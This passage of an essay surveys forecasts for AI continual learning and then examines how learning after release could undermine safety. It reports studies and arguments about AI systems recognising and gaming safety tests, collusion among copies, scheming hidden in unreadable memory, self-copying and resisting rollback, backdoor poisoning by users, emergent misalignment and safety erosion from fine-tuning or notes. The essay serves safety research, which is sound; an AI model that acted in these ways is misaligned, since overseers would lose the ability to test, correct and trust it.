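Kokotajlo acknowledged that a collective couldn't learn to win a war this way, because it can't send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel's longer list of hard cases includes building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and winning elections. Some are harder than others. Thousands of court cases go on at any time, so copies could take part in many of them and pool the results, although each case might last a year. Elections are fewer, and each has its own candidates and issues. Trading gets harder as copies are added, because a pattern that 100,000 copies have learned to exploit soon stops being profitable.

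Patel has suggested that an agent could practise in simulation when a skill allows few real attempts. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari games, would probably beat a human novice after each had played an unfamiliar game for two hours, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every real step. An agent that could build a good enough model of a courtroom or a market could rehearse in it overnight. Patel calls this much more speculative, because simulating the world is far harder than simulating a game. If the simulation contained an error, every copy would also learn the same wrong lesson.

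The collective can make the most attempts at experiments that run on computers, including experiments on how to learn from fewer examples. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that an efficient learning algorithm found inside a data centre would very likely work on real-world tasks too, since the same algorithm mastered chess and Go, and the design developed for text also handles images and sound. If that is right, research into learning would do more for the pool than extra copies would. Cutting E from 1,000 to 100 multiplies what the copies learn by ten. Having ten times as many copies would do the same, but more of them would meet the same situations.

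## Forecasts of when AI will learn on the job

In 2025, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Dwarkesh Patel, in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, would bet at even odds on 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. His example was an AI video editor that after six months knows his taste, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. Douglas's phrase could cover a much simpler product, so the six-year gap may have more to do with the meaning of "solved" than with the state of research.

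### Three standards for "solved"

The easiest standard to meet is any gain from experience, meaning that an agent works better with its accumulated notes or updates than without them. Zvi Mowshowitz had something like this in mind in February 2026, when he predicted that written skills and context would do the job well enough, and that this would be clear within the year. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay on memory-based methods, forecast that they would become "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". It gives a good reason to expect steady progress, which is that AI companies already train agents to summarize their work when their context window fills up, and this takes the same skill as writing a good note.

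Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a question titled *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* LMArena ranks chatbots by users' votes. For a "yes", one of the top 10 models must have a public version that changes its weights automatically during or after users' sessions, and each update must build on the last. Notes, adapters that start afresh each time, training that a user has to start by hand, and weekly batches don't count. These rules exclude the service that lets Google's customers tune Gemini.

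Patel's video editor is an example of the hardest standard, learning at human speed in any job. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had a similar standard in mind when he told Patel in October 2025 that useful agents would take about a decade. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Karpathy meant agents one would hire in place of an employee or an intern. The lack of continual learning was one of several faults Karpathy expected people to spend that decade fixing. Transformer also quotes him saying that the field is "three or four or five" big papers away from solving continual learning. The two remarks are consistent if a big paper appears every two or three years.

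In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems, but he did not say when it would arrive or what would count as achieving it.

### The forecasts and how they stand

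The table lists the main forecasts in chronological order. The latest forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, come from their conversation with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

| Who | When | Forecast | Date or odds | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Developers fine-tune monthly, then weekly, then daily, until they find a better method | Daily by early 2027, better method by mid-2027 | Leading companies still freeze the models they release |
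| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as a person does | 50% by 2032 | Open, and he now expects it sooner |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | 50% by the end of 2028 | Open |
| Amodei | August 2025 | Continual learning is easier than it seems | No date | Too vague to grade |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents that can stand in for employees | About a decade | Open |
| Manifold traders | October 2025 | A major conceptual breakthrough in continual learning for language models | 40% before 2027 | Doubtful |
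| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years | Open |
| Patel | December 2025 | Companies release a first version | 2026 | Partly right |
| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | 5 to 10 more years | Open |
| Douglas | December 2025 | A satisfying solution | 2026 | Right only by the easiest standard |
| Mowshowitz | February 2026 | Skills and context are good enough | 2026 | Right for some work |
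| Manifold traders | March 2026 | A top-ten model updates its own weights for users | 25% before 2027 | Very unlikely |
| Manifold traders | May 2026 | The same | 57% before 2028 | Open |
| Patel | June 2026 | Models improve mainly through experience after release | Possibly by the end of 2027 | Open |
| Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Open |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AI research becomes fully automatic, and slow learning soon disappears | Slightly over 50% in 2027 | Open |
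| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 50% by 2040 | Open |

The betting odds are weak evidence. On the weight-updating question, one trader offered to bet 10,000 units of play money on "no" at even odds, when total trading in the market was only about 18,000 units. The odds for the earlier deadline, also from Manifold, date from two months before the odds for the later one, so the extra year may not explain all of the increase from 25% to 57%.

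### Grading the forecasts for 2026

By the easiest standard, the forecasts for 2026 came true. In this year's tests, agents with external memory often did better than the same models without it, although the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. But products came close to this standard before anyone made the forecasts. In June 2025, Patel was already using Claude Code, which summarised its sessions so that it could continue them. He complained that it would then undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out the reason for it.

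Weight updating in a narrow sense also predates Douglas's forecast. Cursor was retraining its edit-prediction model on users' responses in September 2025, three months earlier. In June 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel noted that no model had yet learned different things for different users in this way. Engram is trying to sell separate models to teams, but no leading AI company has released a general model that keeps updating its weights for the people who use it. If Douglas meant a model of that kind, his forecast has less than four weeks left to come true.

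Patel made a more specific forecast in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He wrote that AI companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be progress but fall short of human level. Companies did release better memory, such as Anthropic's "dreaming", but Anthropic calls that context engineering. In August 2026, Patel still treated continual learning as something to come. He was right that progress would come in stages, but he seems to have expected a recognisable first product too early.

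The October 2025 forecast of a breakthrough is the hardest to settle. Manifold's *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a new concept. Gains from simply building larger models don't count, and a paper with good results is not enough. Google's work on Hope and sleep has new concepts but has not gone beyond research. A model that handles long contexts better would also count, though that could happen without any model remembering from one day to the next what a client said.

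Nobody in the table clearly expected AI to learn on the job at human speed by 2026, and it does not yet do so. Patel (2026) said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

*AI 2027* has the most detailed account of the steps in between, which Kokotajlo summarised in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. In the scenario, developers at first just update models more often, going from every few months to every month, then every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the training data coming from work the model has done on the job. Kokotajlo called the early 2027 version of this "janky". More elegant methods replace it in the scenario around the middle of 2027, once AI is speeding up research.

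The dates in the *AI 2027* scenario have not passed, but there is little public evidence for its early steps. Cursor updated its model more than once a day, but that model does one narrow task. In the scenario, the developer uses its daily-trained model only internally, so outsiders might not see such a system even if it existed. Daily training would also probably fail to meet Manifold's rules, which require updates during or right after a session. People who bet on continual learning there could therefore lose even if events closely followed *AI 2027*.

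Kokotajlo's median forecast for an intelligence explosion was 2027 while he was writing *AI 2027*, but it had moved to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. On the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, he attributed the change to improvements to his group's forecasting model, a possibly slower trend in the length of tasks AI could do, and agents that were a little worse than he had expected. In December 2025, he still thought continual learning would arrive later than it does in the scenario. By November 2026, he thought fully automatic AI research was slightly more likely than not to arrive in 2027.

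Douglas forecasts 2026 and Patel 2032, and most of that gap could come from different definitions of "solved". Forecasters who have human-speed learning in mind still give dates from 2028 to the 2040s, because they disagree about how fast research will go.

### Could automated research shorten the wait?

In June 2025, Kokotajlo thought on-the-job learning was his only serious disagreement with Patel. They gave similar dates for other abilities. Patel gave even odds of AI doing a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices. Kokotajlo thought this was roughly as hard as the work of the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*, which he expected in early 2028. But he expected such a coder to speed up research on algorithms, so a method of learning on the job that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would instead arrive later in 2028.

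Patel's main objection was that systems without a child's ability to learn would not discover how to create that ability. He compared the plan to the old joke about losing money on every sale and making it up in volume. He also thought the AI companies' own behaviour counted against the plan. Automating someone like Sutskever does not require skill with PowerPoint, so he reasoned that companies training models to make slides must expect them to go on learning badly. Kokotajlo answered that automated researchers need only speed up the work people already do. He suggested that if learning on the job is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, and models become good at coding and at interpreting experiments within a few years, the remaining work might take 1 to 3 years instead of 5 to 15.

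This is a fivefold increase in speed. Patel's December 2025 forecast gives a way to estimate the effect of such an increase. If W years of work remain at the end of 2026, at the pace of research when he wrote, and research now goes m times as fast, the wait is W/m years.

| Pace compared with late 2025 | If 5 years of work remain | If 10 years of work remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same | End of 2031 | End of 2036 |
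| Twice as fast | Middle of 2029 | End of 2031 |
| Five times as fast | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |

If Patel was right about how much work was left, research would therefore have to go 2.5 to 5 times as fast from now on for Kokotajlo's date of 2028 to hold.

Some of the work may not speed up. Suppose a fraction f of it has to happen in real time, such as checking whether an agent really is better at a job after six months. The wait is then

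$$T = W\left(f + \frac{1-f}{m}\right)$$

With f = 0.3 and m = 5, five years of work takes 2.2 years and ten years of work takes 4.4. The learner would arrive between early 2029 and the middle of 2031. Speeding up most of the research fivefold therefore only slightly more than doubles the overall pace. Developers could reduce f by testing on shorter or simulated jobs, but they might then choose methods that don't keep working in a real office.

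Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind that autumn. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this will bring so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

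AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems in a high school competition, but in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, noted that there was still very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the problem without those abilities. He thinks AI research needs them even less, because its aim is to find a recipe that trains better models, even if no one has a theory of why it works.

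Douglas's example is the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. He has a half-finished essay on how someone could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already knew that attention could help a network handle long sequences and train in parallel. A very persistent AI system that knows neighbouring fields might find such combinations sooner than people do.

Replay buffers, self-distillation and blocks that learn at different speeds already exist, and learning on the job may only require finding the right way to combine such methods at scale. AI is good at searching through combinations. If the solution requires ideas as new as Sutton thinks it does, AI's mathematical results are less encouraging, because they mostly answer questions that people had already asked.

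The search also needs a way to score each attempt. Cindy Wu objected on X that turning vague aims into measures that a system can't cheat is most of the work of building general AI. Patel proposed several measures in reply, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He added that good learning methods tend to work beyond the tasks they were developed on. Researchers built the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images. They developed reasoning models on high school mathematics and simple code.

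The video game suits this purpose because it measures learning speed directly, a computer can score thousands of attempts a day, and forgetting is easy to test. But a game lacks the vague, delayed feedback that people get at work. An AI could become very good at learning games and still not notice that a client has stopped replying because the last invoice annoyed her. Research on games would probably improve an AI's sample efficiency more than its ability to judge its own work.

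Other researchers expect AI to automate the engineering without fundamentally changing the models. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at running training across many chips. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but will not make models "dramatically different in nature". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, gave a reason in a September discussion with Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgment or can't check itself.

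Patel asked the same group for the most likely technical reason why the world might have no superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge described a scenario, which he considered unlikely, in which continual learning proves too hard to solve and AI becomes extremely good at anything people put into a benchmark but never learns to generalise. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects AI progress to make learning on the job possible.

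Which of them is right depends on how much on-the-job learning AI research requires. It probably requires less than video editing, because a researcher's experiments leave code, logs and results that an AI can read in a later session. But the judgment to pick worthwhile experiments is harder to write down, and people usually acquire it over years of failures.

*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes another way the comparison with mathematics can mislead. It suggests that for several years in the late 2020s and early 2030s, AI could be vastly superhuman in formal fields and still do worse than people at most white-collar jobs. December 2026 looks much like the start of such a period.

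### What AI companies report about their own speed

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, has made the most direct estimate of the current speed-up. Patel cites its conclusion, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the increase. Patel made his forecast of 5 to 10 more years at about the time METR used as its baseline, so the estimate corresponds to the middle row of the table above, with arrival between 2029 and 2031. But learning on the job is not yet a well-scoped task, so progress on it may have sped up less.

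Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) explains that "leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. This share is a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

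OpenAI's figures measure progress less directly. During the summer, the tenth of its researchers who use AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000, which shows how much they value the agents but not what the agents accomplished. OpenAI also says that it has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds on time, that researcher would have nine months to help solve on-the-job learning by the date Kokotajlo originally forecast.

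Companies' statements that AI is improving itself are also hard to compare. According to ABC News, some use "recursive self-improvement" for any help AI gives in improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does so with full autonomy. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that developers have for years used old models to write code for new ones. He said that attempts to have AI train and improve new systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps.

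AI could also do much of the research without speeding it up. If each advance takes more effort than the last, a lab needs more and more help to keep the same pace. The 5 or 10 years in Patel's forecast would then already account for much of AI's help, so that help would not shorten them.

Kokotajlo's forecast depends on the acceleration continuing well beyond what any of these companies has reported. He expects this to happen once AI does all of the research, and thinks AI's inefficient use of data will then "melt away relatively quickly". Erdil estimates a 10–20% chance over the next three years of such a feedback loop, in which improved AI makes much better use of a fixed supply of chips and data.

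### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

Some sceptics hold that language models will never become general AI, so that it needs a new paradigm and must be far off. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the conclusion does not follow even if the premise is true. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted A years will probably last about A more. He applies it to the time since the last big advance. The usual formula for the chance that the wait ends within t years, which gives his numbers, is

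$$P = \frac{t}{A + t}$$

Alexander forecasts the next advance from the time since the last one of equal importance, and gives a 25% chance that it comes within a third of that time. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. He dates deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that big within about five years.

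| Starting point | Years so far | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 40% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 27% |
| Discovery of catastrophic forgetting (1989) | 37 | 12 years | 37 years | 14% |

Google's Hope keeps deep learning but changes the model's design, so a breakthrough like that belongs in the first row. Sutton, who told Sequoia Capital that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, probably means something closer to the second row.

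The third row, which is not Alexander's, applies his rule to the age of the problem and gives a much longer wait. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because for most of those 37 years few people worked on forgetting and their networks were tiny. But it shows how much the answer depends on the starting point. Alexander's version gives the chance of some advance as big as the transformer, which might not be the one that lets models learn on the job.

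He thinks the wait will be shorter than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI will soon add to it. He also expects companies to put a new paradigm to use quickly. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer mostly because developers had to scale up, and they now have the chips. This argument applies only partly to on-the-job learning, because running separate weights for each user would be expensive no matter how many chips a company had used for training.

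Alexander adds that companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep improving. If progress stalled, they would spend a few months trying proposals they already had, then continue from there. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten applied this to continual learning, suspecting that practicality and economics hold it back more than any technical limit, and that companies would find it more attractive if scaling began to fail. Another replied with Byrnes's argument that later training can't turn a model that learned by imitation into a continual learner. If the first commenter is right, the success of frozen models is delaying on-the-job learning, and their rapid progress in 2026 gave companies little reason to switch.

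In June 2025, Patel was gloomier about what would follow a stall. The computing power used to train leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and he thought chips, electricity and money could not support that growth beyond 2030. Progress would then depend on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy ones. He therefore expected the yearly chance of general AI to fall sharply after this decade, and thought the world might stay fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s. His even odds for 2032 combined a good chance of success before about 2030 with a long wait if it didn't come by then, so they did not mean that 2032 itself was especially likely.

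## What continual learning would add to the case for catastrophic risk

If any of these forecasts comes true, people will rely on AI systems that change while they work. That matters for catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI helps someone kill a great many people, or that people permanently lose control of AI. Neither disaster requires continual learning. A frozen model could help a terrorist design a weapon, and a frozen agent could pursue goals that nobody gave it. But a developer that considers its model safe enough to use is relying on four assumptions that learning after release would weaken:

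1. The model that testers examined is the model that people use.
2. Its good behaviour survives whatever it learns later.
3. Nobody hostile supplies the material it learns from.
4. Dangerous abilities appear at a known moment, such as the end of training, so the developer knows when to look for them.

How badly each assumption fails depends largely on where a system stores what it learns, because deleting a file is far easier than removing a learned behavior from a model's weights.

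### Tests that describe an earlier model

What a frozen model does depends only on the text in front of it. What a learner does also depends on its state z_t, which is everything it has retained by time t. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, write the probability that a system responds to input x with output y as

$$p(y \mid z_t, x)$$

If a model's weights are frozen and it has no memory, it does not change after release, so a test before release still describes it a year later. If the model keeps learning, users get a version that has changed since testers measured it.

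In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), Fazl Barez imagines how a system could drift from the version that was tested, even without an attacker. A coding assistant passes its tests because it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Over six months, it learns about such flaws from security researchers who have good reasons to discuss them. Most users who object to a refusal are legitimate, so if the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it comes to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognize safety tests and behave more carefully during them.

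In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) says current tests are too expensive to repeat after every update to a model. In one of her scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. She also warns that a model could adapt to tests it meets repeatedly, until its scores are a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. Developers can switch learning off during a test, but if they keep only the versions that pass, they may still favour versions that are good at looking safe.

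A long memory makes an AI system harder to test, even if its weights never change. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can fill a memory with invented material, but can't easily reproduce months of work in which one note led to the next. They could test copies of systems already in use, though this would be expensive.

Learning weakens the first assumption more for behaviour than for ability. Developers already test versions of a model without its safety training. If such a version can't help anyone build a weapon, the released version won't become able to just because it gradually stops refusing. But that test doesn't cover knowledge the model picks up later. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data, but a model that learns on the job could acquire it from documents it reads there.

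### Whether good behaviour survives new lessons

The evidence on weight changes comes mostly from fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, an effect now called emergent misalignment. The same code had little effect when the training data presented it as teaching material, so the apparent intention behind the examples mattered as well as their content.

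*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises later findings. Dickson fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code, and 0.68% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without the fine-tuning. The rate doubled when the models had to answer in a structured data format. Insecure code had mostly failed to make Qwen 2.5 models misaligned, but training on bad medical advice did so in one of them. Across six models, bad medical advice and risky financial advice were among the most harmful training topics. Agents will probably work in both medicine and finance, and some of the advice they learn from will be bad.

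A rate of 0.68% is about one answer in 150. If that rate carried over to 100,000 copies that each did 20 jobs a day, about 13,600 jobs a day would go wrong. Most of these failures would do little damage, and agents doing ordinary work would rarely train on material as bad as deliberately insecure code.

Removing harmful examples from the data may not be enough. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, described a model trained on harmless personal details, such as a favourite soup and composer. The details fitted Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Even thorough safety auditors would have approved every item in that data.

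Ordinary training can also erode good behaviour. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measured 15 aspects of models' behaviour after they were trained for new tasks. Safety, factual accuracy and willingness to follow control instructions were often among the worst affected. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, degraded behaviour the most and the fastest. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improved task performance with much smaller changes in behaviour. That is encouraging for systems like CLaaS, although CLaaS's best results came from self-distillation, which resembles copying and would need its own test.

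*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studied something closer to on-the-job learning, because its systems generated their own training material. Models with 7 or 14 billion weights improved at coding by setting themselves problems and solving them. All of them became less safe, although their practice contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, with safety checked every ten steps, the decline was gradual. A separate agent learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before this training, but no longer did so afterwards.

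A short course of safety training repaired only part of the damage. It raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The models tested were mostly small and open, and some had initially received little safety training. A leading company would do much more to preserve safety, but it would also update its model far more than 200 times.

### Agents that change only their notes

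Frozen models can also behave worse after gaining experience. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with frozen weights practise fixing software bugs for three rounds and write down the strategies that worked. With those notes in its context, the agent refused requests to write harmful code far less often, and it carried out 20.6% of them, up from 0.6%. The notes were about fixing bugs, so the most likely explanation is that they made the agent treat every request as a job to finish.

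In another test, Shao and colleagues wrote the records of past work themselves. They tested seven leading models, including GPT-5, in 40 situations in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. No model did anything unsafe without the records, but with them the models acted against the interests of users or their employer in an average of 71.8% of cases. One medical agent with a record of success at reassuring people suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Because the records were designed to reward bad habits, the test shows how readily models follow a misleading record, but it is weak evidence of how often real work would produce one.

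One simulated service agent built its own record over 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it refunded an unreasonable customer and received a high rating. By round 60, it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score had collapsed. Each check used only ten questions, but the case suggests that a learning agent's safety may decline too suddenly for regular tests to give advance warning.

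Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how experience can weaken a good habit. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to use a coding tool on mathematics problems, then froze the weights and showed the model a history of its own attempts. The model lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. The model could solve easy problems either way, so skipping the tool earned it 1.0 points instead of 0.5. On hard problems, using the tool earned more on average if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

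After five easy problems, the model used the tool much less on hard ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The accuracy of a version without the extra training fell from 54.8% to 50.3%. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, which would have a margin of error of about eight points, so the smaller decline could be chance. The model had learned that it didn't need the tool on easy problems and wrongly applied that to hard ones.

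The table collects some of these results. Its third row comes from a test in which Shao and colleagues let software rearrange the steps an agent followed, without changing the agent's weights or notes. The resulting procedure was to make three attempts and combine them, which favoured the most detailed answer even when the detail was harmful.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
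| Dickson | Weights | Misaligned answers | 0.07% | 0.68% |
| Shao and colleagues | Notes | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Shao and colleagues | Steps the software follows | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Han and colleagues | History in the context window | Hard problems attempted with the tool | 57.3% | 17.2% |

The rows show that a model's behaviour can change even when its weights are frozen. They measure different things, so they can't be used to judge whether notes or weights are more dangerous.

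Small losses could also add up. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates that a 1% loss of safe behaviour per update, too small for a single check to notice, becomes a 40% loss after 50 updates. This is arithmetic, with no measured rate behind it, and it assumes that nobody repairs anything. Suppose that each update removes a fraction l of safe behaviour, and that safety training then recovers a fraction ρ of whatever is missing. The share of safe behaviour settles at

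$$s^* = \frac{\rho}{\rho + l(1-\rho)}$$

With l = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, it stops falling at about 92%. Regular repair can therefore matter more than preventing every loss, if it works on the kind of damage that learning causes.

### New beliefs and old values

Learning something new can also change an AI's behaviour without changing its values. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Seth Herd compares this to a child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An AI trained to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people, store that conclusion and then apply its values very differently. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a similar point about changes in what a model counts as deception or harm. A model that reliably refuses a request while frozen may stop refusing after it learns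 to see the request as something else.

A frozen model can reason its way to an odd conclusion, but without memory the conclusion disappears when the session ends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents will reflect on their goals because the goals conflict. For example, an agent meant to be both helpful and honest will sometimes have to choose between the two. If it saves a general rule for such choices, later sessions will inherit the rule, and the agent may apply it in cases its developer never considered.

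Such changes could be improvements, as they often are in people. There is little evidence about how common or large they would be. Herd suggested testing this in simulated text worlds, where researchers could watch an agent's beliefs change without waiting for agents that are good at real jobs.

### Hostile lessons and how they spread

A model that learns on the job learns from its users, and some of them will be malicious. Patel asks how a company that pools lessons from all its users could stop them from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. For example, an attacker might teach a shared accounting model to approve any invoice containing a certain phrase. Patel raises the problem but does not test it.

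Some of the pooling methods described earlier would make this easier. If a company distils the sessions that users rate highly, an attacker can give their own session a thumbs up. Corrections from millions of honest users would dilute most false lessons, but they would do less against a behaviour triggered by a secret phrase that no honest user types. Companies that offer fine-tuning can screen a whole dataset before they train on it, whereas an attacker could feed a continual learner one innocent-looking example at a time.

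Shao and colleagues tested a related route, in which agents take in software tools from the internet. They created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time, or 69.0% when told to check each project for safety first. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting such code, but an attacker can try many times.

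Bad lessons might spread without an attacker. Alex Mallen describes how in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*. An AI might occasionally dislike how its developer treats AIs and leave a note in a shared memory urging later copies to do something about it. Most passing dispositions have no lasting effect, but one that includes a wish to influence future copies will tend to reproduce itself. Mallen worries that this could turn a model that rarely misbehaves into one that consistently seeks power.

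Regular memory resets would limit how far such a disposition spreads. If one session in 100,000 starts with it and its share doubles every day, it reaches nearly every session in 17 days. If the developer restores a clean memory every week, the share never exceeds about 0.13%. If each affected session passes it to fewer than one other on average, the disposition dies out even without resets.

Mallen called the threat speculative in May 2025 because nobody had seen a clear example. Han and colleagues did show copies of a model learning bad behaviour from one another in a game. Eight agents chose whether to collude, which succeeded only if enough of them took part. Before any training against collusion, they colluded 76.8% of the time when four colluders were enough. The most effective training cut this to 35.7%, but the rate rose again over three rounds as agents saw collusion succeed. When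 success needed six or eight colluders, early failures led them to collude less. Experience therefore strengthened whichever behaviour brought better results, and carefully designed rewards could make it strengthen good behaviour.

How copies pool what they learn also matters. If they write to a shared memory, or the company trains its model on their transcripts, one copy's ideas can reach the others directly. Reinforcement learning from people's ratings passes on less, because people decide which behaviour to encourage.

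### Abilities that build up during internal use

A frozen model's abilities change little between the end of training and release, apart from what better tools and instructions can bring out, so testers can check for dangerous ones in that period. A model that kept learning could acquire dangerous abilities after those tests, while a company was using it for its own work. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June. A model that updated daily would go through about 120 versions in that time.

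Testers could easily miss a slow rise in a model's dangerous skills. Suppose its score on a test of those skills goes up by a third of a point a day, and the test has a margin of error of three points. Comparing each version with the previous day's would not reveal the rise, although the score would be 40 points higher after four months. Testers would catch it within a few weeks if they compared every version with a fixed starting point and set a limit on the total change. This fix takes little effort, but somebody has to run the tests even when no release is due.

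*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that companies will keep their least restricted learners in-house and release tested snapshots. This would protect the public from much of the drift described above. But the learners that are hardest to understand would then be working on the company's own code and research, where a misaligned system could interfere with the training of its successors. If AI does much of the research by then, as Kokotajlo expects, the learner may also help improve its own learning.

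Continual learning adds a real risk, but a smaller one than it first appears. Companies already use frozen models internally before release, so the end of training was never a perfect time to check them. A company can also monitor a few internal systems more easily than millions of copies at its customers' offices. The risk grows if learning makes abilities rise quickly, but agents' gains from experience have been modest so far.

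### Reading the notes and rolling back

The most practical reply to the risk case is for developers to keep lessons in text that people can read and delete, which would make several of the dangers above much easier to find. Mallen's essay for Redwood Research cites Ryan Greenblatt on the importance of long-term memory that people cannot read for scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims from its developers. A scheming agent with no lasting memory has to work out its plan again in every session, but with this kind of memory it could store the plan where nobody could see it.

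Even if the notes are readable, people could not check everything that 100,000 copies write. Other AI systems would have to do most of the checking, and they might miss the same things. The dictator experiment shows that statements that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Text is also easier to copy than weights, so an agent whose learned personality is stored in a few files could start new copies of itself elsewhere without stealing a huge model.

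Simple instructions help a little. When Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat its notes as reference and make its own decisions, its refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Developers can also restore an earlier version if they saved it. If the lessons are stored in an adapter, they only need to remove the adapter. With a shared model, going back a month would discard everything every copy had learned since then, including the useful lessons, so a company would be tempted to patch the problem instead. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls for evidence that developers can trace an unsafe lesson to the update that caused it, contain its effects and keep it from coming back. If an agent learned to mislead customers because a company's bonus scheme rewarded it, for example, deleting the lesson would help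 only until the agent learned it again from the same scheme.

Restoring a model to an earlier version does not undo what it has already done, such as leaking a weapon design. Restoring also works only if the system lets people do it, and Byrnes doubts that powerful agents that learn mainly from experience would.

### Testing where a learner might go

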